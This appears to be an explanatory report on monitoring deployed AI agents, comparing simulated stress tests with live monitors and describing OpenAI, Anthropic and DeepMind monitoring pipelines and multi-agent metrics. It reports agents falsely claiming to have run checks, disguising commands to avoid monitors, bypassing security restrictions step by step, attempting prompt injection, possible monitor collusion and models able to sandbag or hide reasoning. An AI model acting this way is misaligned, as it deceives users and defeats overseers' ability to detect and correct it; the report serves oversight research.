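# Monitoring deployed AI agents, and what simulated stress tests can contribute

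## What a simulated stress test and a live monitor each measure

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in a series of steps. It reads files, runs commands, queries a database or sends a message, then uses the result to choose its next step. Developers have used agents for programming, customer support and research. An agent can give a wrong answer, as a chatbot can, but it can also use the wrong tool, follow a malicious instruction, expose sensitive information or act outside the scope its operators approved (*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, 2026).

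An agent's trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Much of the work of checking agents is comparing the trajectory with the outcome.

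Before release, developers run stress tests, which are runs in an artificial setting that a tester has chosen to provoke failures. After release, they use a live monitor, a system that reads the trajectories of agents doing real work and flags the suspect ones. Stress tests alone are not enough, according to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The tests mostly take place in controlled environments that cannot account for real use, and the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams worked without any benchmark set and relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which split users between two versions of a product.

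A simulated stress test and a live monitor each produce a fraction, the number of bad runs over the total number of runs, and the two fractions are easy to confuse. This section uses the example of an agent that claims to have run a check it never ran. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls this "phantom invocation": the agent reports a tool call or command that does not appear in the trajectory and invents its result. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) records a similar real incident, in which an agent repeatedly claimed to have reverted an unauthorised configuration when it had not.

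In an invented example, a developer stress-tests a coding agent 200 times and finds a phantom check in 40 runs, or 20%. The developer then releases the agent, and 12 of its 1,000,000 real runs contain a phantom check, or 0.0012%. The first rate is nearly 17,000 times the second, although both are correct.

### Six differences

In the stress test, the tester chooses the inputs. To provoke a phantom check, she might give the agent a repository whose test command does not work, ask for a bug fix, and add that the release is waiting only for confirmation that the tests pass. All 200 runs start from some version of this situation. Live inputs come from users, and if the test command works in most of their repositories, the situation rarely arises. It makes sense for the tester to create it deliberately, because at the invented live rate she would need about 80,000 ordinary runs to expect a single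 phantom check.

She also knows the right answer because she built the setting. In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, the agent left a faulty function unchanged and reported "All tests passing." The tests it could see covered only whether the code imported and how it handled empty inputs. The evaluators had also written a hidden validation, which failed on a non-empty input, so they could mark the claim false without guessing.

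Anthropic lists "ground truth on how agents actually perform" among the strengths of production monitoring and a lack of ground truth for grading among its weaknesses. The two entries are compatible because live trajectories show real behavior, but nobody writes a hidden validation for a live task. A phantom check is one of the easier cases to grade, since a monitor can search the trajectory for the command the agent claims to have run. This works only if the record is complete, because a command missing from the log looks the same as one the agent never ran. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) accordingly includes capturing all reasoning steps, tool calls and observations in its pre-deployment checklist.

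Searching the record for missing commands won't catch every false report. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build other agents, compared final reports with trajectories and found six unsupported reports among its "Creation" tasks. In four of them, the agent had run something, but it vouched for code, or a path through the code, that had never run in its final form. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the agent passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the requested pull request tracked a different branch.

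A tester who uses a simulation knows the right answer only for the things it represents. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and physical runs of agents that control smart-home devices. All 240 trials with lights passed in the simulator, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second, too brief to show up in a check of the light's settled state.

A tester can repeat a run with one thing changed. If phantom checks fall from 40 in 200 to 3 in 200 (also invented figures) after she repairs only the test command, she has good evidence that the broken command was a cause. Each run must start clean, because runs that can see traces of earlier ones are not independent observations. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the history left by earlier trials. A live run can't be repeated in the same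 way, because the user may have merged the code by the time an alert arrives, and the same request, sent again, may well produce an accurate report. A/B tests are a partial substitute, but they take days or weeks and can compare only versions that the company is willing to give users.

Mistakes in a simulation do little damage, whether the agent or the grader makes them. A phantom check in a test repository harms nobody, and if a faulty grader produces a wrong score, someone can reread the transcripts and correct it. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 scored 42% on one benchmark until a researcher found grading bugs and ambiguous tasks, and 95% after the fixes and a change to a less restrictive harness (the software that runs the model as an agent). In live work, a phantom check can put untested code into a product. The monitor's own errors also matter there, because it can let harm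 through by missing a case, or raise a false alarm that takes a reviewer's time or delays a user who did nothing wrong.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation for customer-service agents in which every tool that would change something returned a synthetic response. The simulation therefore could not harm customers, but it also did not test the real side effects, delays and behaviour of the systems behind those tools.

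Speed matters more for a live monitor than for a simulated stress test. The same customer-service simulation ran 100 trajectories in under ten minutes, which helps developers iterate, but taking all night would have done little harm. The grader can also wait for the run to finish and read all of it. A live monitor has a deadline set by the agent's next action. For a phantom check the deadline is fairly generous, since the verdict only has to arrive before the user relies on the claim. A monitor meant to stop a destructive command has to judge an unfinished trajectory before the command runs.

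Finally, the two rates have different kinds of denominator. The 200 in "40 of 200" is the number of attempts the tester chose to make, and she could raise the failure share by dropping the easier half of her scenarios. The million in "12 of 1,000,000" counts what users asked for, but it still depends on the unit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives live rates per 100,000 assistant turns in ChatGPT. It also notes that a single agent trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a rate per run and a rate per action could differ by a factor of hundreds for the same behaviour. Live rates also depend on which traffic is sampled. The study's ChatGPT sample leaves out enterprise and API traffic and conversations with file attachments, and the paper notes that its rates best represent the traffic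 that remains.

### Why neither figure yields the other

A live rate is an average over all the situations in which users put the agent. If $w_i$ is the share of live runs in situation $i$, and $f_i$ is the share of those runs that contain a phantom check, then the live rate is

$$r = \sum_i w_i f_i.$$

The stress test estimates $f$ at 0.2 for one situation, the broken test command. It gives no information about $w$, because the tester set $w$ to 1 when she chose the scenario. Nor can $f$ and $w$ be worked out separately from the live figure of 12 cases per million runs. The situation could arise in 60 runs per million and produce a phantom check one time in five, arise in 12 runs per million and always produce one, or arise in 12,000 runs per million and produce a phantom check one time in a thousand. These possibilities call for quite different repairs.

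The difference would remain even with a perfect simulator. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, as a metric's value in simulation minus its value in the real environment. The paper attributes the gap to mismatches between the two environments in what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what counts as success. Such mismatches are common and can be large. But a simulation with none of them, a perfect copy of a real repository with a real broken command, would still return about 20%, because this agent invents a check that often in that situation.

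Real pairs of figures show much the same pattern as the invented pair. Williams and colleagues compared failure rates on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts on which models had misbehaved before, with rates in ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment on 21.0% of the challenging prompts for that category and in 63.4 of every 100,000 live turns. For non-violent wrongdoing, which means help with illegal conduct that involves no direct physical violence, the model failed on 0.0% of the challenging prompts, but the live rate was 11.4 per 100,000. The challenging prompts can also give the wrong direction of change between models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on violent-wrongdoing prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The challenging prompts gave the right direction in 16 of 27 such comparisons. These are chat turns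 rather than agent runs, and a language model labelled them, but there is no obvious reason why live rates should be easier to predict for agents.

To estimate GPT-5.4's live rates from its test results, Williams and colleagues fitted a curve for each category relating test results to live rates for three earlier models. The estimate for harassment was tolerable, at 47.6 against a measured 63.4, but for non-violent wrongdoing it was 0.7 against 11.4. This method needs live data from earlier releases, so it does not derive a live rate from a stress test alone.

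### The terms for a monitor's accuracy

The 12 phantom checks are the true number, which an operator would not normally know. What the operator has is a set of flags. Suppose the monitor flags 100 of the million runs and that reviewers, reading those 100, confirm 9 (all figures invented):

| | Phantom check present | No phantom check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the run | 9 | 91 |
| Monitor does not flag it | 3 | 999,897 |

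The base rate is the share of real trajectories in which the misbehaviour occurs, here 12 in a million. Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 9 of 12, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags, here 91 of 999,988, or about 9 in 100,000. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that are true cases, here 9 of 100. Precision depends on the base rate, so it can be low even when the monitor almost never flags a harmless trajectory. For the same reason, precision measured on stress-test trajectories does not carry over to live ones.

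Reviewers fill in only the top row of the table, because nobody reads the other 999,900 trajectories. The operator would therefore report 9 cases when there were 12, and could not compute recall without another source of known cases. In a stress test, the tester can fill in all four cells.

Many monitors give a probability instead of a flag, so it also matters whether they are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match observed frequencies. If a monitor assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of a hundred runs, about seventy of them should be bad. A monitor calibrated on the stress test, where one run in five is bad, will tend to give probabilities that are far too high on live traffic, where bad runs are much rarer.

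### Three uses of simulation

People run simulations of agents for at least three purposes, and a design that suits one of them can be useless for another.

A tester trying to find out which failures can happen wants the most provocative inputs she can devise. One phantom check in 200 runs shows that the agent can make one, and the exact rate hardly matters. For example, the customer-service simulation in *Screen Before You Serve* caught failed tool calls and a faulty serving configuration before they reached any customers. Finding no failures is weaker evidence that none can happen, as the 0.0% result on non-violent wrongdoing shows.

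Estimating how often a failure will happen calls for the opposite choice of inputs: a sample that matches what users really ask. Williams and colleagues take real past conversations and regenerate the next reply with the unreleased model, a method they call deployment simulation. It also gives the model fewer cues that it is in a test, to which it might otherwise adapt its behaviour. Their category nearest to the phantom check is "Lying About Tools", in which the model misstates tool outputs or invents results. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 198.2 cases per 100,000 turns and measured 206.8, though some other categories missed by far more. (That live rate is about 170 times the invented 12 per million. The units and the definition differ, but nobody should take the invented figure as a guide to how rare such claims are.)

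The third purpose is rehearsal, which tests the monitor and the people who respond to its alerts. A developer might plant 50 trajectories with known phantom checks in the monitor's feed and see how many it flags, how long the alerts take to reach someone, and whether that person responds correctly. This use has less published support. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, recommends simulated workloads and fault injection, the deliberate introduction of failures, to test the whole path from observation to response. It proposes that future studies measure detection delay, the success of the response and the human effort involved, as well as detection accuracy. According to the same review, evidence that many monitoring approaches are effective remains weak.

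A simulated stress test could measure a monitor's recall, which live review cannot, but the result applies to real cases only to the extent that the planted cases resemble them. A monitor could catch all 50 planted cases by searching for missing commands and still fail to flag the agent that ran its 225 tests and pushed the work to the wrong branch. The test also can't measure the base rate, because the developer chose how many cases to plant.

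## How a live monitoring system for AI agents works

In a live monitoring system, software records each trajectory, and a model then reads the record and grades anything suspicious. People look at the worst cases and decide what to do, which may include changing the agent or its instructions. Choices made in the early steps limit what the later steps can find.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a post on how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the user wanted or breaks the company's rules. A staff member who works on the monitor summarised the post in *How we monitor internal coding agents* on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, and answered questions there. The agents are hard to monitor because, as Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, they can reach some company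 systems, read the code and documentation behind safeguards, and sometimes try to alter those safeguards.

### Capturing the trajectory

A monitor can evaluate only what is recorded. OpenAI's monitor receives the whole conversation: the messages from user and developer, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. One LessWrong commenter asked why OpenAI left out the last 0.1%, since including it should add only about 0.1% to the work. Another pointed to the original post, which says the missing traffic comes mostly from bespoke or local setups. Those logs are presumably hard to collect rather than hard to review.

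The 99.9% figure covers only OpenAI's coding traffic. According to an August 2026 technical report from OpenAI, the company had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding, not on research workloads such as training runs and evaluations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar gap. Anthropic monitored its internal coding agents, and some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most evaluations it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. A commentary on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the monitoring still misses some employees and some usage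 on sensitive clusters. Anthropic could not confirm part of its account of one incident because no monitoring record existed.

Reviewing every run takes a lot of computation, so an operator may review only a sample. A sample is enough to estimate how often a common behaviour occurs, but poor for catching a rare one. If a million runs contain 12 phantom checks, as in the invented example above, a 5% sample will contain 0.6 of them on average.

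In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a mixture of full coverage and sampling. One monitor read only the agent's completions, meaning what the model writes at each step. For most internal users, it covered every completion with extended reasoning in the most common harnesses. Another monitor also read the prompt, which carries the earlier history of the run, but it sampled only 25% of the steps with tool actions in those harnesses, plus everything the completion-only monitor had flagged. A quarter is less thin than it sounds, because each sampled step brings the earlier history with it. If the sampling is independent from step to step, the chance that this monitor reads at least one step of a run with $n$ such actions is

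$$1 - 0.75^n,$$

or about 94% for ten actions. For less common kinds of internal traffic, the rate fell to 0.2% or lower.

Full capture also collects a lot of confidential material. OpenAI has the model read everything and shows people only the interactions that look problematic. A LessWrong commenter worried that publishing the coverage figures could help a future model evade its monitor. The post's author replied that other companies seemed to be doing worse on monitoring, and that making monitoring an industry norm mattered more. Anthropic published its sampling rates but withheld the details of known weaknesses to keep them out of future training data.

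### Automated review

OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of trajectories in five months. Even ten million would be more than 65,000 a day, so a model has to read them first. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time.

The operator has to decide how much of a run to show this model at once. Checking one action at a time is quick, but it can miss a plan that unfolds over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work unaided for very long periods. In one case, the model got past a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI then built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary.

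The March monitor reads a session only after it has ended, too late to prevent a mistake. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) explain how Google DeepMind chooses between delayed and immediate review. Delayed review is enough for low-risk, reversible actions, but particularly dangerous ones, such as a major cyberattack, require a monitor that blocks them before they run. DeepMind used a prototype to review a million coding tasks after they had finished, and used the results to help build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The live monitor lets the company respond to problems, such as unintended deletion of data, as they emerge.

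Monitors that can block an action tend to look for fewer things. In August, Anthropic described a classifier for its evaluation environments that watches for aggressive attempts to probe or escape them and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, an "auto-review" mode sends a tool call to a second model for review before the call runs, but only if it needs elevated permissions. The narrow scope makes sense because a false alarm from a blocking monitor stops legitimate work.

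OpenAI's July monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has been tuning it to interrupt less.

The first objection on LessWrong was that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor its latest model. A commenter asked why a model that had started scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) would report itself. The author agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for and measure collusion, but still favoured the strongest models as the main monitors, partly because the misalignment seen so far was mostly an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also runs several monitors, including older models, on every trajectory. Another commenter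 doubted that older models would be cheaper. Smaller versions of new models might be, but developers distil them from the larger models by training them to imitate those models, so they could inherit the same misalignment.

Anthropic used an older model, Opus 4.6, to monitor Mythos Preview. The two models are not independent, since Anthropic trained both, and it looked for collusion directly. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, and chose a substantial minority of them at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They did not find many important misses, or any signs of intentional tampering with scores. They also ran small simulations that gave a monitor a reason to overlook misbehaviour by another copy of itself. Nothing worrying happened, though Anthropic concedes that Opus 4.6 did most of the grading and that the scenarios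 were probably not very realistic.

The LessWrong author's reply is reasonable for agents that break rules out of eagerness, because they have no evident reason to collude. It is much weaker for a scheming model, and OpenAI has no confirmed case of scheming in real use to test the monitor on.

A monitor can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. After Anthropic made this change to the monitor that reads prompts, the monitor flagged 100% of a set of synthetic dangerous transcripts, up from 92%. But it also flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, up from 0.3%, so the next stage had more than three times as many flags to handle.

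### Severity grading and human review

OpenAI's monitor gives each suspect interaction a category and a severity level. Tarre reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts over the five months, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke failures. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. The moderate-severity alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. The count includes red-teaming and leaves out anything the monitor missed or graded lower, so it doesn't measure how often the agents misbehave.

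The behaviour OpenAI found included disguising commands to avoid monitors, calling other copies of the model to get around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, and attempting prompt injection against users (feeding them text designed to hijack a model that reads it). The company had not detected sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in real use. Most of the events DeepMind's prototype flagged also involved no adversarial intent. Shah and Flynn attribute many of them to agents misreading a request or being too eager to fulfil it.

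Grading is harder when the severity depends on a motive. In one of OpenAI's cases, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began to reply with demands that the "user" run destructive commands. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. A commenter on OpenAI's post thought the agent was trying to make the prompts stop, and saw no reason not to call it a serious attempt at injection. The post's author replied that the commands would probably not have ended the loop, and that the agent seemed to be repeating material from its training against such attacks. The same record would therefore get a different severity grade under each reading. The author also accepted a correction to the post's statement that OpenAI had seen no motives beyond the original task, and agreed that it would have been better to say the models' goals seemed myopic, meaning that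 they did not extend past the task at hand.

Grading can also discard true cases. Anthropic puts a second stage between its monitors and its researchers to remove common kinds of false positive and summarise what remains. For the monitor that reads prompts, this stage filters out 95% of the flags. Researchers then read around 50 trajectories a week from the whole pipeline. The monitors flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. Neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage emphasised the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic says it would have liked to see them.

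Human reviewers make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some model training environments that had real flaws, but reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. These environments stayed in training longer than they should have, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

The LessWrong summary says OpenAI's target is to send higher-severity cases to human review within 30 minutes, while Tarre describes a system that reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion and alerts the relevant teams. In both descriptions, the target covers only the time until a case reaches a person, who still has to decide what to do.

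### Response, and changes to the agent

In March, moderate alerts went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. One investigation concerned an agent that hit an access restriction and tried several ways around it before settling on a compliant approach. The developer's instructions had encouraged the behaviour, so OpenAI rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

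OpenAI went further with the long-running model it described in July. After the model bypassed restrictions during internal use, the company suspended access to it and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, because it had found that its models became worse at remembering them. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The replay is modest evidence about new failures, because it covered failures OpenAI already knew about and, due to chance differences, the model did not always repeat them. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access.

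The August plan, which followed the Hugging Face incident, changed what happens when reviewers are unsure. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system surfacing concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on terminating evaluations automatically when nobody answers. Under the plan, OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement after studying the incident.

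Anthropic's April report describes a looser procedure. Staff post strange behaviour on the company's Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They may reverse the damage, search for similar actions, patch the monitor or change how the company trains its models. Major problems are more likely to get a dedicated team than rare failures with no clear path to serious harm. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model, and expected they might miss subtle cases.

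A model rewarded during training for avoiding a monitor's flags may learn to hide the flagged behaviour instead of stopping it. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training environments to avoid creating this incentive. It also tries not to train on the chain of thought for the same reason, but found that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident.

### Dependence on the chain of thought

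An agent's chain of thought can reveal intentions that may be unclear from its actions. The long-running model that got past the security check in small steps wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to circumvent the check. A monitor that saw only the individual actions would have had much less evidence of that intention.

OpenAI's confidence in its monitor rested partly on this openness. The March post reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others. A LessWrong commenter called employee reports a low bar and asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The post's author replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that OpenAI's monitors should detect a model considering or planning one because its models currently seemed very easy to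 monitor and unable to control their chains of thought. The author added that trying to train models to obscure their reasoning, and testing the monitor against attacks more generally, was now a high priority. OpenAI also conceded that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic.

The premise about control looked weaker six months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to its system card (the safety documentation that accompanies a release), as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. Astra also has more control over what it writes there. Forkast, a news site, reports that it scored 60.9%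 for chain-of-thought controllability, against 16.1% for Sol.

When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they do not show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and in its other evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But the March reply needs only one of its assumptions to fail. If a model can plan an attack without writing the plan down, its reasoning no longer gives the monitor advance warning.

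Several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's Astra model uses an architecture that handles some of its reasoning in a less legible form. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

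OpenAI responded by adding misalignment monitoring to all use of Astra with tools by people outside the company, which it says takes significant computation. It also called for auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought. Shah and Flynn expect DeepMind to need such methods too. They write that once models can hide their reasoning, monitors will have to analyse behaviour and perhaps inspect the model's inner workings. DeepMind's plan requires stronger detection for models that are better at evading it. Some checks, such as searching the log for a missing command, already work without the chain of thought.

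### Ordinary industry practice

The companies in *Measuring Agents in Production* mostly use simpler controls, such as keeping runs short and having people check the results. The study combined 20 case studies with survey responses on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the surveyed systems, 68% run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Some teams also restrict the agent's access. In one case study, the agent writes bug reports for engineers and doesn't change anything in the live system.

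In the systems the study covers, people do much of the reviewing that OpenAI and Anthropic assign to a model. The study reports that 74% of the systems depend primarily on human evaluation, while 52% use a model as a judge. Only 31 respondents answered this question, and they could choose more than one method, so the 74% is better evidence of how common human checking is than of how much each team relies on it. All the case-study teams that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. The judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts receive the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. The random sample gives the teams a chance to find errors in responses that the judge scored with high confidence.

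Such close supervision is practical partly because the agents often don't need to respond quickly. In the survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and many of the agents in the case studies work in the background. The figures date from April to November 2025, and respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. According to the study, the figures should not be treated as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. But stopping every ten steps for a person's approval would defeat the purpose of an agent built to work alone for hours or days, so its operator has to rely much more on an automated monitor.

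## What simulations of many agents measure

The monitors described so far read one trajectory at a time, and some harms don't show up in any single trajectory. Suppose a hundred buying agents deal with a hundred selling agents, and the buyers increasingly choose sellers who answer quickly over sellers who deliver what they promised. Each deal may look acceptable to a reviewer while the share of bad deals keeps rising. To notice this, an operator needs a population metric, which is computed over many agents or interactions.

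Two simulators from 2026 show what such metrics look like. SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) is an open-source research tool by a small team. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes its formulas and main experiments. Most SWARM agents are short scripts, not language models. They draw numbers from fixed probability distributions according to a type, such as "honest" or "deceptive", and an ordinary laptop can run the main experiments. Emergence World, by the company Emergence AI, puts language-model agents in a simulated town for 15 days. SWARM's metrics are easier to analyze, so they come first.

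### From observable signals to a soft label

In SWARM, one agent proposes an interaction and another accepts or rejects it. Each interaction has a true value, +1 if it is beneficial and −1 if it is harmful, which nobody can observe. SWARM estimates this value from five things that an observer could record: progress on the task, the number of times an agent had to redo the work, the number of times a verifier rejected it, the number of flags for tool misuse, and the change in the other agent's engagement. It merges the rejections and misuse flags into one signal, which leaves four. Their weighted sum is the proxy score, a number that stands in for the outcome nobody can observe:

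$$\hat{v} = 0.4\,(\text{progress}) + 0.2\,(\text{rework}) + 0.2\,(\text{checks}) + 0.2\,(\text{engagement}).$$

Progress and engagement range from −1 to 1. The other two signals start at 1 and fall with each failure. With $n_r$ reworks, $n_v$ verifier rejections and $n_m$ misuse flags,

$$\text{rework} = 2(0.3)^{n_r} - 1, \qquad \text{checks} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(2(0.4)^{n_v} - 1\right) + \left(2(0.5)^{n_m} - 1\right)\right].$$

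The first failure lowers the rework signal the most. One rework takes it from 1 to −0.4, and a second takes it only to −0.82. Aiersilan and Savitt give progress double weight because they regard it as the only direct measure of the outcome. They keep the remaining weights equal because they had no data from a real domain to justify anything else.

SWARM then turns the proxy score into a soft label, an estimated probability between 0 and 1 that the interaction was beneficial:

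$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\hat{v}}}, \qquad k = 2.$$

The argument for keeping a probability is that a pass/fail label discards information. If an interaction has a soft label of 0.6 and the system records it as "safe", the record omits the 40% chance of harm. That may not matter for one interaction, but a thousand like it would include about 400 harmful ones.

This reasoning works only if the soft labels are calibrated. Aiersilan and Savitt concede that theirs are not, and that real use would require checking them against many human-labelled outcomes. The formula also limits soft labels to between 0.12 and 0.88, because the proxy score stays between −1 and 1, so even a flawless interaction counts as 12% likely to be harmful. One table in the paper gives adversarial agents an average soft label of 0.098 under the default settings, which is below the formula's minimum.

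### The metrics, worked through by hand

Here are six invented interactions, A to F:

| | Progress | Reworks | Rejections | Misuse flags | Engagement | Proxy score | Soft label | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.85 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | yes |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | yes |
| D | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.77 | yes |
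| E | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | no |
| F | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.42 | 0.30 | no |

For B, the proxy score is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the soft label is 1/(1 + e^(−0.96)) = 0.72.

The toxicity rate is the average estimated chance of harm among accepted interactions. It has nothing to do with toxic language.

$$\text{toxicity} = \mathbb{E}[1 - p \mid \text{accepted}]$$

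For A to D this is (0.15 + 0.28 + 0.40 + 0.23)/4 = 0.265.

The quality gap compares what the agents accepted with what they turned down:

$$\text{quality gap} = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{accepted}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{rejected}]$$

The accepted interactions average 0.735 and the rejected ones 0.515, so the gap is 0.22. If the agents had accepted F and rejected A, toxicity would rise to 0.40 and the gap would fall to −0.19. A negative gap indicates adverse selection, the economists' term for a market in which the worse offers are the ones accepted. Computing the gap requires a soft label for every rejected interaction. The simulator can supply these labels, but a rejected deal in live traffic usually leaves no outcome to score.

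Interaction D gets a higher soft label than B, even though the agent in D made no progress and the agent in B did most of the job after one correction. D scores higher because nobody sent the work back and the other agent responded very positively. SWARM's deceptive agents are designed to follow this pattern, with high engagement, little rework and almost no real progress, so a soft label can be high for the behaviour it is meant to detect.

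Conditional loss measures what selection does to the payoff $\pi_a$ of the agent that proposes the interaction:

$$\text{conditional loss} = \mathbb{E}[\pi_a \mid \text{accepted}] - \mathbb{E}[\pi_a]$$

In SWARM's baseline, a beneficial interaction is worth 2 and a harmful one −1, split equally between the two parties. Without taxes, transfers or reputation, each party's payoff is $\tfrac{1}{2}[2p - (1-p)] = 1.5p - 0.5$. The payoff averages 0.60 over the accepted interactions and 0.49 over all six, so the conditional loss is +0.11, which is a gain despite its name. Here the conditional loss adds no information beyond the soft labels, but it does when taxes and penalties fall on some agents more than others.

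The documentation of the SWARM software adds two metrics that need replays, in which the simulator makes the same decision several times. Incoherence is

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{Var}[\text{decision}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{error}]}.$$

The project treats a high value as a sign of unstable decisions, but for a single yes/no decision, the ratio falls as errors become more frequent. If the decision is coded 1 or 0 and comes out wrong in a fraction $q$ of replays, the variance is $q(1-q)$ and the expected error is $q$, so the ratio is $1 - q$. A system that errs in one replay out of ten scores 0.9, one that errs in half of them scores 0.5, and one that is always wrong scores 0. The metric can separate sporadic errors from systematic ones, but it does not measure how many errors there are.

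Illusion delta is meant to catch systems that look better than they are:

$$\Delta_{\text{illusion}} = C_{\text{perceived}} - C_{\text{distributed}}$$

$C_{\text{perceived}}$ is the average soft label of accepted interactions, and $C_{\text{distributed}}$ is 1 minus the average disagreement between replays. If replays of the six decisions disagreed half the time, the delta would be 0.735 − 0.5 = 0.235, which would count as "fluent but fragile" in the documentation. If they disagreed a tenth of the time, it would be −0.165. The documentation describes a low delta as the mark of a genuinely stable system, but a system can be stable and still undesirable. One that accepted interactions with an average soft label of 0.3, and made the same decisions in every replay, would score −0.7.

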